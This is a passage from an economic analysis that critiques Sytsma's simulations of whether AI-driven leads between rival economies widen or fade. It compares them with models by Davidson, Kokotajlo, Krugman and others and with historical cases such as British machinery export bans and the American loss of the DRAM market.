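Correcting the range for μ could have the opposite effect. If μ equalled −λh, as equal spending shares imply, and AI did nearly all the work, almost no runs would converge. The share of runs that converge could therefore be anywhere from near zero to more than half, depending on which range is corrected.

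#### Why the flywheel almost disappears

In the companion essay, Sytsma says flywheel runs are rare because they need a "very narrow set of conditions". The flywheel inequality is easy to satisfy, holding in about 86% of draws with a negative λx (an original calculation). The difficult condition is that hardware must remain ample while deployment grows.

If the gaps grow at 0.2 a year and capital is fast, hardware keeps up only when the technology gap is at least twice the deployment gap, even with μ and λh at the most favourable ends of their ranges (0.1 and −0.1). If μ were 0.2, a technology gap half the size of the deployment gap would be enough. Sytsma gives a similar explanation in the report, suggesting that the flywheel may start a divergence that hardware reinvestment then sustains. The count of two therefore reflects the low ceiling on μ. It does not show that learning from deployment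 is unimportant, because the 80 hardware runs depend on such learning too.

### The shares are not probabilities

Sytsma defends the wide ranges by arguing that precise estimates would be artificial where there is hardly any evidence. Wide ranges cover possibilities that narrow ones might miss, and a pattern that appears across many assumptions is less likely to be an accident of one calibration.

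RAND has long worked this way. Its *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" for situations where experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. Davis (2012), in a review of RAND's work on national-security planning, contrasts deep uncertainty with calculating the odds in poker, where the rules and probabilities are known. When they are unknown, analysts explore a wide space of possibilities to find the regions that pose special risks or opportunities, and look for strategies that work reasonably well across many possibilities. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes this use of models from prediction and notes that people often confuse the two.

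In exploratory work, uniform draws cover the space evenly, so the share of runs that reach 100 measures how much of the chosen space leads there. That share would be a probability only if every draw were equally likely to describe the real world. This would require a λx between 0.4 and 0.5 to be as likely as one between −0.2 and −0.1, and nothing in the evidence supports that.

Sytsma says that the simulations are not forecasts, but the companion essay takes the finding that 40 to 60% of runs reached the threshold as evidence that "Decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". That goes too far, because the share of runs that reach the threshold doesn't show how ordinary their assumptions are. By Sytsma's own account, a positive λx has no historical precedent. When λx is not positive, about one run in eighteen reaches 100.

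The table shows how much the headline results change as λx is positive more or less often, with the outcome rates from the previous table held fixed (original arithmetic).

| Share of draws with a positive λx | Runs that converge | Runs that reach 100 | Positive λx among runs that reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 51% | 13% | 61% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 83% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 21% | 51% | 96% |
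| 90% | 6% | 70% | 99% |

Someone who gives λx a one in ten chance of being positive would therefore get a DEA-100 share of about 13%, a quarter of the published figure. That share would still depend on Sytsma's ranges for everything else, including how large a positive λx can be, so it would not be a real probability either.

### Which findings survive different ranges

The ranges chosen for a model's inputs can considerably affect which inputs appear to matter most, according to *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025), a guide to methods for ranking inputs by importance. Extreme bounds may produce a different ranking from narrower ones. The guide cites Paleari and Confalonieri's recommendation to collect the ranges used in different studies, draw new ranges from them and repeat the whole analysis for each draw.

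Sytsma also finds that reducing capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of DEAs by less than one percentage point, and that widening the range for depreciation to 1–25% makes no material difference. Neither quantity affects whether a lead widens in the stability tests, however, so these checks could hardly have changed the balance between convergence and divergence. Another check changes the archetypes' coefficients by 20%, but this tests only four points rather than the ranges. Sytsma reports no run with a different range for λx, although that change is the most likely to alter the results.

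Drawing the parameters independently is also questionable. If strong learning and fast diffusion tend to occur together, as *The Task Frontier Race* predicts, β would usually be high when λx is strongly negative. Strong learning with slow diffusion, the combination that most favours accumulation, would be rarer than in the simulation. The share of negative draws that reach 100 would probably fall below 5.5%, even with every range unchanged.

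The finding that a lead can diverge without frontier feedback still holds, because it takes only one plausible combination of coefficients to establish it. The stability tests already show that such a combination exists, and the 82 runs also show that the gap can become extreme within twenty years. A longer head start still makes a widening lead larger but does not make a fading one widen. The equations guarantee this as long as the feedback strengths stay constant and the head start does not change whether hardware is scarce in the long run.

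The published median times to reach 100 are less reliable because they leave out every run that had not reached 100 by year 20. In the companion essay, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years for runs with a positive λx, some of which take only about three, and 14.5 years for those with a negative λx. But only about one in eight divergent runs with a negative λx reached 100 by year 20, so the 14.5-year median describes only the fastest of them, and the typical one takes more than 20 years.

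Sytsma infers from these times that a rapid rise to dominance indicates strong frontier feedback. That is reasonable within the chosen ranges. With fast capital and scarce hardware, a gap can grow by at most 0.32 a year when λx is negative, compared with 0.65 when it is positive (an original calculation). But the 0.32 limit depends on μ never exceeding 0.1. If μ could be as high as 0.37, the upper end of the range implied by equal spending shares, accumulation alone could produce growth of about 0.61 a year. We then couldn't tell from such fast growth whether self-improving AI or heavy investment in hardware was responsible.

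## Compare the answer with economic models built differently

Sytsma's equations hold every feedback constant, treat all production as one good and leave out trade. Other models of leaders and followers drop one or more of these assumptions, and the answer often changes. In some, leads widen faster than in Sytsma's simulations. In others, a lead widens for a while and then stops growing, or the follower overtakes the leader, which cannot happen in Sytsma's equations.

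### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, first considers how AGI would affect a single economy. Output would pay for more AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output. Davidson expects this loop to make growth superexponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. He notes, however, that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

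In the simplest version, countries neither trade nor copy one another, and each follows the same curve:

output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. Output grows at a yearly rate of k times its own square, so an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. Suppose k is 0.05 and the leader's output starts at 2 and the follower's at 1. At first, the leader grows at 10% a year and the follower at 5%. After eight years their outputs are 10 and 1.67, a ratio of 6. A year later they are 20 and 1.82, a ratio of 11. The leader's output would become infinite after ten years, so the formula must fail before then. Davidson's argument needs the formula to hold only until the leader produces nearly everything. He thinks getting that far would require output to double every couple of years.

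Sytsma's λ would be about 0.07 at the start of this example, since a log gap of 0.69 produces a growth difference of five percentage points. If λ stayed at that level, the ratio would be 3.8 after nine years. But λ rises to 0.38 by year nine, because it depends on the economies' sizes as well as their ratio. Someone who projected from an early measurement of λ would badly underestimate the later divergence.

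Because total size matters in this model, followers can respond by combining. Suppose the leader has an output of 2 and two followers have 1.5 each. If all three stay separate, after six years the leader has 5 and each follower has 2.7. If the followers trade so freely that they act as one economy, together they have 30. Davidson therefore concludes that a country must first exceed half of world output, or lead a bloc that does. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson suggests that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution, which he puts at eightfold, would take the United States alone to about 70%. If the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, that ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73%.

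No country can make everything it needs, however, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Davidson considers a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of total output, and he argues that the loss would be brief because growth would already be very fast. Under his equation, this is true only late in the process. With k at 0.05, a leader whose output fell from 20 to 6.7 would recover in two years, but one whose output fell from 2 to 0.67 would need twenty (an original calculation). Gradual decoupling would avoid the fall in output, but growth would be slower.

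Growth also might not accelerate this much. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares an economy that lets AI agents replace workers and researchers with the same economy restricted to assistive tools, assuming diminishing returns to research as knowledge accumulates. On average, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large, although in some simulations it was several orders of magnitude larger. The paper compares two policies rather than two rivals, but its results suggest that a leader with agents might end up with an economy much less than a hundred times the size of that of a follower with only tools, even if the follower copied nothing.

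### Does copying speed up too?

Davidson is least sure about diffusion. If we add it to the example, whether the lead widens or narrows depends on how fast diffusion is relative to growth. When the gap is small, the growth difference in his equation is roughly the gap multiplied by the growth rate. If diffusion closes the gap at 0.14 a year, λ is therefore roughly the growth rate minus 0.14. The lead narrows while the economies grow more slowly than about 14% a year and widens once they grow faster.

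The table gives the leader's output divided by the follower's under three assumptions about diffusion. The figures are original calculations with k set to 0.05. In the last row, diffusion starts at 0.14 and rises in proportion to the leader's growth rate.

| Diffusion | Start | 5 years | 8 years | 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Constant | 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Rises with growth | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

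With constant diffusion, the lead narrows for more than four years, then widens without limit. Diffusion can prevent this only if it accelerates along with growth.

Whether diffusion would accelerate depends on who does the copying. Human engineers would need about as long as they do now to take apart a new machine and work out how to manufacture it, and the machine might be obsolete by the time they finished. A follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy much faster, perhaps as fast as the leader invents, because a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. Diffusion could therefore weaken as the follower's AI fell further behind.

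Davidson expects considerable diffusion by default. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of performance against the computing power used for each answer. He thinks this graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Buyers of robots and chips can also take them apart to see how they work. The leader's companies would have a strong motive to work abroad, because AI supplies thinking but they would also need workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. An American AI company might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German owners might keep most of the profit.

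To stop this, the leader's government would have to ban profitable sales and accept a smaller economy now in return for a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson thinks an American-led bloc might do so by extending its controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries, or a small group might after seizing power. On this account, λ depends partly on political choices.

The essay's second argument is that a leader could make its lead permanent by claiming the resources of space, even if the lead did not reinforce itself. An economy that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and others would eventually catch up, but the leader might claim these resources before they did. The resources are vast, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed them in proportion to their output, a leader with 90% of world output would make its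 lead permanent even though the gap had stopped widening. If the first arrivals could take nearly everything, a country with 60% might end up with more than 90%, although Davidson leaves open whether they could.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress were gradual. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He judged that a country thirty years ahead of all others in the industrial era could have conquered the world, so at the faster pace a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would be in that position.

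In Kokotajlo's toy model, such a project doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use all public innovations as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the largest secret stock has the most to work with, even if it does little of the world's research. He also argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because people would still be doing the leaking and spying. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb.

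A few months later he found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true of Davidson's equation. In the example without diffusion, the follower stays exactly ten years behind, even as the output ratio rises from 2 to 11.

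Public research makes the lead in time shrink. Suppose the leader has 120 ideas, the follower has 100 and each gains 10 a year, so the follower is two years behind. Progress then becomes ten times faster, mostly through public research. Over the next year both gain 90 public ideas, and the leader adds 10 secret ones to the follower's 8. The leader is now 22 ideas ahead instead of 20, but the follower can cover that distance in less than three months. The ratio between their stocks has also fallen, from 1.2 to 1.11. (The numbers are original, but the reasoning is Kokotajlo's.)

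Sytsma cites the 2019 argument without mentioning that its author had withdrawn it. The withdrawal shows that a growing income ratio need not mean a longer wait for the follower. It does not refute the idea of a decisive economic advantage, because the ratio can keep growing while the delay stays fixed. A follower that stays ten years behind will have what the leader has today in ten years, whatever the ratio is by then. This may be enough if the follower needs a fixed capability, such as a reliable nuclear deterrent, but not if it has to match what the leader can do at the time.

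Part of the original argument may still hold. In the comments on the review, one reader suggested that power might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. Another argued that hoarding becomes easier if technology speeds up more than spying does. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads.

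A project that keeps its innovations secret also gives up sales, so competitors that do sell can outspend it. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already go for years without a profit. That reply is weaker in a fast-growing economy, where a few years without sales could leave a company's backers far behind those of its rivals. A government can avoid this problem by taxing the companies that sell. This helps explain why the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose forecast was Kokotajlo's starting point, accepted that a major nation might pull ahead but doubted that a company could.

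Rivals might also unite and withhold their technology from the leader. Kokotajlo answered that AI research depends on a small number of talented people talking face to face, so it is harder to pool research than to pool trade. He added that a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive advantage, but this means the original leader could still lose its advantage to a coalition.

### When the leader has more reason to invest

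In Sytsma's model, the leader builds more hardware because it has more income. Economists who study competition between firms ask instead which firm gains more from the next improvement. Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler's *Investment and Market Dominance* (2001) models firms that repeatedly invest in lower costs or better products. Because the leader sells more, it gains more from a given cut in unit cost. Its investment also takes sales from its rival, which then has less reason to invest. Together, these effects can widen the lead, a pattern known as increasing dominance.

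A small example, constructed for this comparison, shows how much the incentives can differ. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 10 minus their combined output, and each chooses how much to make. The leader's unit cost is 3 and the follower's is 4. Cutting unit cost by 1 would raise the leader's profit by 4.0 but the follower's by only 2.7. The leader therefore has more reason to invest unless the improvement costs it over 1.5 times as much as it costs the follower. It might well cost that much if the leader has to invent what the follower can copy. Athey and Schmutzler recognise this exception, since their result can reverse when the leader's investment is less effective than the follower's.

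Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, study two firms that each exert effort to shift the gap between them in their own favour. They find that the gap tends to move towards the point where the firms' combined profits are highest, although other influences, such as the cost of effort, can outweigh this tendency. It arises because, when a further step by the leader would raise combined profit, the leader gains more from taking it than the follower would gain from preventing it. In the example, combined profit is 8 when both firms have a unit cost of 4. It rises to 9.9 when the leader's cost falls to 3 and to 12.9 when it falls to 2, so the gap should tend to widen.

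Increasing dominance is a poor guide to competition between rival states, such as the blocs in Sytsma's model, and a better guide to competition between AI companies. A firm that falls behind can accept lower profits or leave the market, but a government that fears domination may value catching up far more than the leader values moving another step ahead.

Even a dominant company would find it hard to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that a company has a monopoly on frontier AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion elsewhere. It would overtake the rest only if its capital doubled every month. He estimates that soon after AGI, capital would double about once a year, so the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the race should start after AI's rapid self-improvement had ended,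 when capital might multiply faster, and now thinks the company's chances are better than his estimate suggests.

### Lock-in and leapfrogging

Learning from experience can make a lead permanent without making it grow for ever. Paul Krugman (1987) shows this in *The Narrow Moving Band, the Dutch Disease, and the Competitive Consequences of Mrs. Thatcher*. In his model, each industry becomes more productive as it gains experience, and part of that experience spills over to other countries. The country that starts ahead in an industry produces all of that industry's output and so gets all of the direct experience, which locks in the pattern of specialisation.

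The productivity gap in Krugman's model still has a ceiling. If a quarter of the leader's experience reaches the follower and each doubling of experience raises productivity by 25%, the leader ends up with four times the follower's experience and about 1.6 times its productivity. The ratio then stays there. The follower could win the industry only if its wages fell below 64% of the leader's. With Sytsma's β, the technology gap has no such ceiling, because a deployment lead of constant size adds to it every year. In Krugman's model, a temporary push, such as a few years of protection, can also move an industry to another country for good, so a follower that acted at the right time could benefit from lock-in.

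Experience can even put the leader at a disadvantage. *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, by Elise Brezis, Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon (1993), models a new technology that is worse than the old one at first but will eventually be much better. The leader has so much experience with the old technology that switching would reduce its output. The follower would lose less output by switching, and it pays lower wages.

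In this illustration, the leader's wage is 2 and the follower's is 1. With the old technology, a worker makes 100 units in the leader's country and 45 in the follower's. A beginner with the new technology makes 70 units in either country.

| Labour cost of 100 units | Old technology | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Follower | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The leader keeps the old technology, while the follower adopts the new one, undercuts the leader and begins to gain experience with the new technology. As it improves, the follower takes the lead.

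In Sytsma's equations, once the leader is ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, the follower can approach parity but never pass it. The coefficients that link the gaps are never negative, so no term can push a gap below zero. The simulations therefore leave out the possibility that a lead might end because the follower overtakes the leader.

It is unclear how often AI would provide such an opening. A new kind of AI that ran poorly on existing chips and data centres would reduce the value of the leader's investment. But cheap labour, which gives the follower its opportunity in the model, would no longer matter if AI did all the work, so the follower would need another advantage, such as cheap energy or a greater willingness to abandon what it had already built.

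### The same technology can still divide countries

A follower might also fall behind even if its AI is as good as the leader's. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, by Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2020), models this possibility. It treats AI as robots that substitute closely for workers, and assumes that the robots improve equally in a rich and a poor country. The countries differ only in their general level of productivity.

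Higher wages in the rich country give its firms more reason to replace workers, so they use more robots and gain more each time robots improve. If capital can cross borders, it also moves to the rich country, where it now earns more, and the poor country's output falls for a time. So even instant diffusion of AI would not by itself keep incomes from diverging. But the mechanism depends on a large difference in wages, so it applies more to rich and poor countries than to two rich rivals. It also differs from the feedback in Sytsma's definition, because improvements in robots drive the divergence, whether or not the lead speeds up those improvements.

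### Trade can share the leader's growth

Sytsma's economies make the same good, so if the leader produces ten times as much as the follower, it earns ten times as much. When countries make different goods and trade them, the leader's extra output lowers its price, and the follower gains by buying it cheaply. If both countries have the same tastes and trade is free,

income ratio = (output ratio)^(1 − 1/θ)

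where θ (theta) measures how easily buyers substitute one country's goods for the other's. The table starts with two equal economies and then raises the leader's output tenfold while the follower's stays the same. The formula is standard in trade theory, and the application to this case is original.

| Substitution between the two countries' goods (θ) | Leader's income ÷ follower's |
|---|---|
| Difficult (0.5) | 0.1 |
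| Moderate (1) | 1 |
| Easy (4) | 5.6 |
| Perfect, as in Sytsma's model | 10 |

When θ is 1, the price of the leader's goods falls exactly as fast as its output rises, and both countries can consume about 3.2 times as much as before. When θ is 0.5, the price falls faster than output rises, so the leader becomes poorer relative to the other country. Sytsma's model, which has a single good, is therefore the case most favourable to divergence.

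The follower's protection lasts only while the follower sells something that the leader's AI cannot make or replace. If AGI could produce everything, the two countries' goods would become close substitutes, and the last row would apply. Minerals, land and specialised factories might hold their value for longer, which is why Davidson expects owners of foreign factories to have some bargaining power. Trade can also hurt the follower. In an extension of their model, Alonso and colleagues let robots replace only unskilled workers. This lowers the prices of goods made mainly by those workers, and a country that exports such goods may become permanently poorer.

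### Catch-up that changes with the gap

Sytsma keeps the strength of diffusion constant however large the gap becomes. A larger gap gives the follower more to copy, though, so catch-up might strengthen. Sytsma concedes that this would make divergence less common and eventually stop the gap from growing. Where it stops depends on how much catch-up strengthens. A simple version is

change in the gap per year = (0.14 − c × gap) × gap

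in which c sets how quickly catch-up strengthens, and the gap stops growing at 0.14 ÷ c. The table starts from an income ratio of 1.5 (original calculations).

| c | Ratio after 20 years | Ratio in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 790 | No limit |
| 0.02 | 34 | about 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

All four cases fail Sytsma's stability test in the same way, because the test applies only near parity, where λ is 0.14 in each. But the follower ends up with about a quarter of the leader's income in one case and less than a thousandth in another. Only the first case would cross Sytsma's hundredfold marker within twenty years.

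Catch-up could also weaken as the gap grows, if a follower far behind lacks the experts or equipment to use what it copies. Suppose the change in the gap is (0.1 × gap − 0.14) × gap. A lead smaller than about 4 to 1 then closes, and a larger one widens. The size of the lead would determine whether it closes or widens, whereas in Sytsma's equations it has no effect on the direction of change. A long enough head start could therefore turn a fading lead into a widening one.

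The next table sets the models side by side.

| Model | What widens the lead | What narrows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma | Better AI, learning from use, reinvested income | Diffusion and erosion at constant rates | Fades to parity or widens without limit |
| Forethought, growth argument | Larger economies grow faster | Diffusion, trade among followers | Widens without limit if the leader's bloc has over half of world output and blocks diffusion |
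| Forethought, resources argument | First claims on resources in space | Equal access to those resources | Makes an existing lead permanent and may enlarge it |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 argument, later withdrawn | Secret innovations | Public research, leaks, lost sales | Grows in ideas but can shrink in time |
| Athey and Schmutzler | The leader gains more from each improvement | Cheaper improvement for the follower | Widens unless the follower's investment is much more effective |
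| Budd, Harris and Vickers | Combined profits rise with the gap | Combined profits fall with the gap | Tends towards the highest combined profit |
| Krugman | Experience within each industry | Spillovers of experience, lower wages | Permanent specialisation with a limited productivity gap |
| Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon | Experience with the current technology | A new technology and lower wages | The follower can overtake |
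| Alonso and colleagues | High wages encourage the use of robots | Higher productivity in the poor country | Widens as robots improve, even with equal access to them |
| Trade in different goods | The leader's output grows | Its prices fall | The income gap grows more slowly than the output gap and may shrink |
| Catch-up that strengthens with the gap | Any of Sytsma's feedbacks | Copying increases as the follower falls behind | Levels off at a finite gap |

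## Try the test on past technological leads

In the companion essay, Sytsma writes that history's commanding technological leads "have always eroded", and gives Britain's machinery and American semiconductors as examples. Both leads did erode, but the followers already had their own engineers and capital. The industrial countries' lead over most of the world grew for more than a century.

Nobody has estimated β, ρ or μ for these cases, so the stability tests cannot be run on them directly. The table instead shows how fast each gap changed. The incomes per head come from Pritchett (1997), *Divergence, Big Time*, and the market shares from Irwin (1996), *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. The shares are for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips computers use to hold data temporarily. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the average yearly change in the log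 gap, in percentage points.

| Leader ÷ follower | Start | End | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain ÷ United States, income | 1.33 (1870) | 0.77 (1960) | −0.6 |
| Britain ÷ Germany, income | 1.71 (1870) | 1.02 (1960) | −0.6 |
| United States ÷ Japan, DRAM sales | 2.3 (1978) | 0.27 (1986) | −27 |
| Richest ÷ poorest country, income | 8.7 (1870) | 38.5 (1960) | +1.7 |
| Richest ÷ poorest country, income | 38.5 (1960) | 45.2 (1990) | +0.5 |

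### Britain could not keep its machines at home

Parliament tried to stop diffusion by law. It banned the export of machines for making silk stockings in the 1690s, and *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later acts that extended the bans to other textiles, metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather. An official notice in The Gazette shows that the law covered every tool and part for cotton, steel and iron, and even models and plans. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and the ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843.

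William Gladstone, the minister who moved its repeal, told Parliament that customs officers had thought the law unworkable for almost twenty years. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that exporters took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If officers seized some of the pieces, the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum, because they were useless to anyone else. The government also licensed some exports, but exporters shipped these in instalments, so officers could hardly check whether the parts belonged to a licensed order. A nineteenth-century treatise reprinted by HackerNoon puts the cost of insuring machinery smuggled out of England at 30 to 40%.

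Gladstone estimated that foreign manufacturers had paid about 50% more than British ones for their machines while they depended on smugglers, and 20 to 30% more once Belgium had its own machine-makers. Supporters of the ban estimated that machinery made up no more than 5% of the value of the goods it produced. On those figures, even the 50% premium would have raised a foreign competitor's costs by only about 2.5% (this report's calculation). Gladstone was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to understate the ban's effect, but he conceded that it had seemed to protect Britain's monopoly for a time.

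The ban also helped to create competitors. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was a year of heavy speculation. In an earlier debate, recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of machinery*, a speaker complained that skilled machine-makers were emigrating to build abroad the machines they could not export. After Britain relaxed its controls on cotton machinery, manufacturers in Zurich stopped making it because they could not compete with Lancashire.

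Britain's lead in income lasted much longer than its lead in machines. Broadberry and Irwin, in *Labor Productivity in Britain and America During the Nineteenth Century*, find that American industry was already well ahead of British industry in output per worker by 1840, before the ban ended. Britain stayed ahead overall because its services were more productive and because so many Americans still worked on farms. The United States overtook it decisively only in the 1890s. Frankema, Woltjer and Smits, in *Changing economic leadership*, place the change earlier than the standard historical income data do, so the date is still disputed. Germany did not catch up with Britain until about 1960, according to Pritchett's figures.

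The clearest reinforcing feedback was in services. According to *Explaining Anglo-German productivity differences in services since 1870*, Britain's advantage came from economies of scale in a highly urban economy with strong international connections, where firms benefited from being near one another. That advantage faded only as Germans left farming from the 1950s onwards and Germany invested heavily in equipment and skills. In *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?*, Broadberry (1998) concludes that both countries caught up largely by moving workers out of agriculture and improving their services, rather than by gaining on Britain in manufacturing.

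Sytsma attributes the loss of Britain's lead to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. This explanation therefore fits Britain's lead in machines better than its lead in income, which lasted at least fifty years longer. Sytsma's equations also do not allow for the outcome of the American case, in which the follower overtook the leader and kept pulling ahead.

### Memory chips gave followers a fresh start every three years

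American firms had 70% of the world DRAM market in 1978 and 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%. Learning from production should have protected the Americans. As much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, but with experience the failure rate can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied 32 firms and seven generations of chip between 1974 and 1992 and estimated that costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's accumulated experience doubled. They had no data on costs and inferred them from prices and market shares, but earlier studies had also found substantial learning.

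Some of this learning leaked to competitors. A chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as one of its own chips, and it made no clear difference whether the other firm was in the same country. Suppose the leader has made 100 million chips and its only competitor has made 10 million. The competitor's unit cost would be 2.1 times the leader's without leakage, but about 1.4 times with it (an original calculation).

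The leader's remaining advantage then disappeared with the next generation of chips. A new generation arrived about every three years, usually with four times the capacity, and experience with the previous chip helped appreciably in only two of the seven generations. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven firms entered the market and five left. Japanese firms only had to match what American firms knew about one chip, rather than everything the Americans had learned since 1970, and they took about two-thirds of sales in the new generation.

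This gives a rough value for β, the strength of learning from use. A 1% increase in experience lowered costs by about 0.32%, and about a third of experience went out of date each year, so β was about 0.1 (an original estimate). That is near the bottom of Sytsma's range of 0 to 1. Deploying AI would produce a more durable lead if what developers learned from one model carried over to the next.

Reinvestment did not save the American lead either. The American semiconductor industry increased its capital spending from $637 million in 1978 to $2.8 billion in 1985, or from 10% to 17% of the value of its shipments. Spending fell by a third over the next two years, but by then the Japanese were already well ahead in DRAMs. These figures leave out Japanese spending, so they don't show whether the Americans were outspent. In any case, equipment bought for one generation of chips lost much of its value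 when the next arrived, and Irwin notes that a firm unprepared for the change could lose its sales within months.

Japan had help catching up. American companies that could not invest directly in Japan licensed their technology to Japanese firms in the 1960s and 1970s. The state-owned telephone company, NTT, later passed designs and production methods for two generations of DRAM to Japanese manufacturers at little cost. Demand at home came largely from consumer electronics makers, which bought 47% of the semiconductors sold in Japan in 1984, compared with 8% in the United States. Irwin and Klenow found no evidence that Japanese firms learned faster from experience, which was a popular explanation at the time.

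The United States lost less ground in semiconductors as a whole than in DRAM. Its share of the world semiconductor market fell from over 60% at the end of the 1970s to about 45% in mid-1985, equal to Japan's. American shipments more than quadrupled between 1978 and 1991. So the episode shows how quickly a lead in one product can vanish, but it provides little evidence about national income.

### Most of the world fell further behind

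Pritchett had no income data for most poor countries in 1870, so he estimated the lowest average income per person they could have had. It was $250 a year, at 1985 prices and adjusted for the lower cost of living in poor countries. The lowest five-year average on record was $275, in Ethiopia in the early 1960s. He estimated that at $250, people would have eaten about 1,600 calories a day, too few for productive work, and that too many children would have died for the population to sustain itself.

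American income per head more than quadrupled between 1870 and 1960. Any country still below $1,000 in 1960 must have grown more slowly than the United States, because otherwise its income in 1870 would have been below the assumed minimum of $250. Of the 125 countries with data, 42 were below $1,000 in 1960. The $250 minimum is a cautious assumption, because if the poorest country had more than that in 1870, the gap was smaller then and has widened by more than the table shows.

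Pritchett's figures conflict on whether the difference in growth rates increased as the gap widened, as it would in a self-reinforcing lead. The difference between the richest and poorest countries fell from 1.7 percentage points a year before 1960 to 0.5 points afterwards. But in a separate set of 28 developing countries, average growth was slower than in the rich countries by about 0.3 points a year before 1960, 0.7 points in the 1960s and 1970s, and 1.2 points from 1980 to 1994. Neither comparison settles the question, because the first covers only the richest and poorest countries and depends on the assumed minimum, and the second includes few of the poorest countries.

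Then the trend reversed. Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time* (2018) reports work by Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, who found that poorer countries began to grow faster than richer ones around 1990. The tendency was weak at first and much stronger in the following two decades. Project Syndicate's *In Search of Convergence* describes two centuries of divergence followed by three decades of convergence. A λ that stayed positive throughout could not produce this reversal, so either the regime changed or something other than the lead itself had been driving the divergence.

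Even a country that grows faster than the leader can take a long time to catch up. If it grew two percentage points a year faster, it would need about 190 years to close a 45-fold gap (an original calculation). And only some countries catch up with the leaders, a group that Dowrick and DeLong refer to as a "convergence club".

Countries can join such a club. China's income per head grew by about 0.6% a year between 1870 and 1960 and by 6.5% a year from 1980 to 1994, while the rich countries averaged 1.5% in both periods. Since the leaders grew no faster, China's acceleration must have come mainly from its becoming able to use more of the available technology and capital.

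### A technology can arrive without coming into wide use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. A later study of 31 technologies, *How do new technologies diffuse*, found an average of 41 years. It also found that developing economies used the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

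Adoption lag and intensity of use affect a lead differently. If a follower adopts a technology 40 years late but eventually uses it as much as the leader, the gap in deployment closes. If it adopts the technology at once but never uses it more than half as much, the leader stays ahead by at least a factor of two. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separate the two effects in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), using 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found, as quoted in the blog post *technologies and their diffusion* (2018), that lags converged across countries, with technologies reaching poor countries sooner and sooner, while intensity of use diverged.

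Within a single technology, the gaps do tend to shrink. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* puts the average rate at 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. The rate for technologies developed since 1925 was three times that for older ones, so it falls between 4 and 12% (this report's calculation). Sytsma's range for the erosion of a deployment lead is 9 to 36% a year. History suggests that deployment leads last longer than most of the simulations assume, which would make the flywheel easier to sustain.

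### Who was able to catch up

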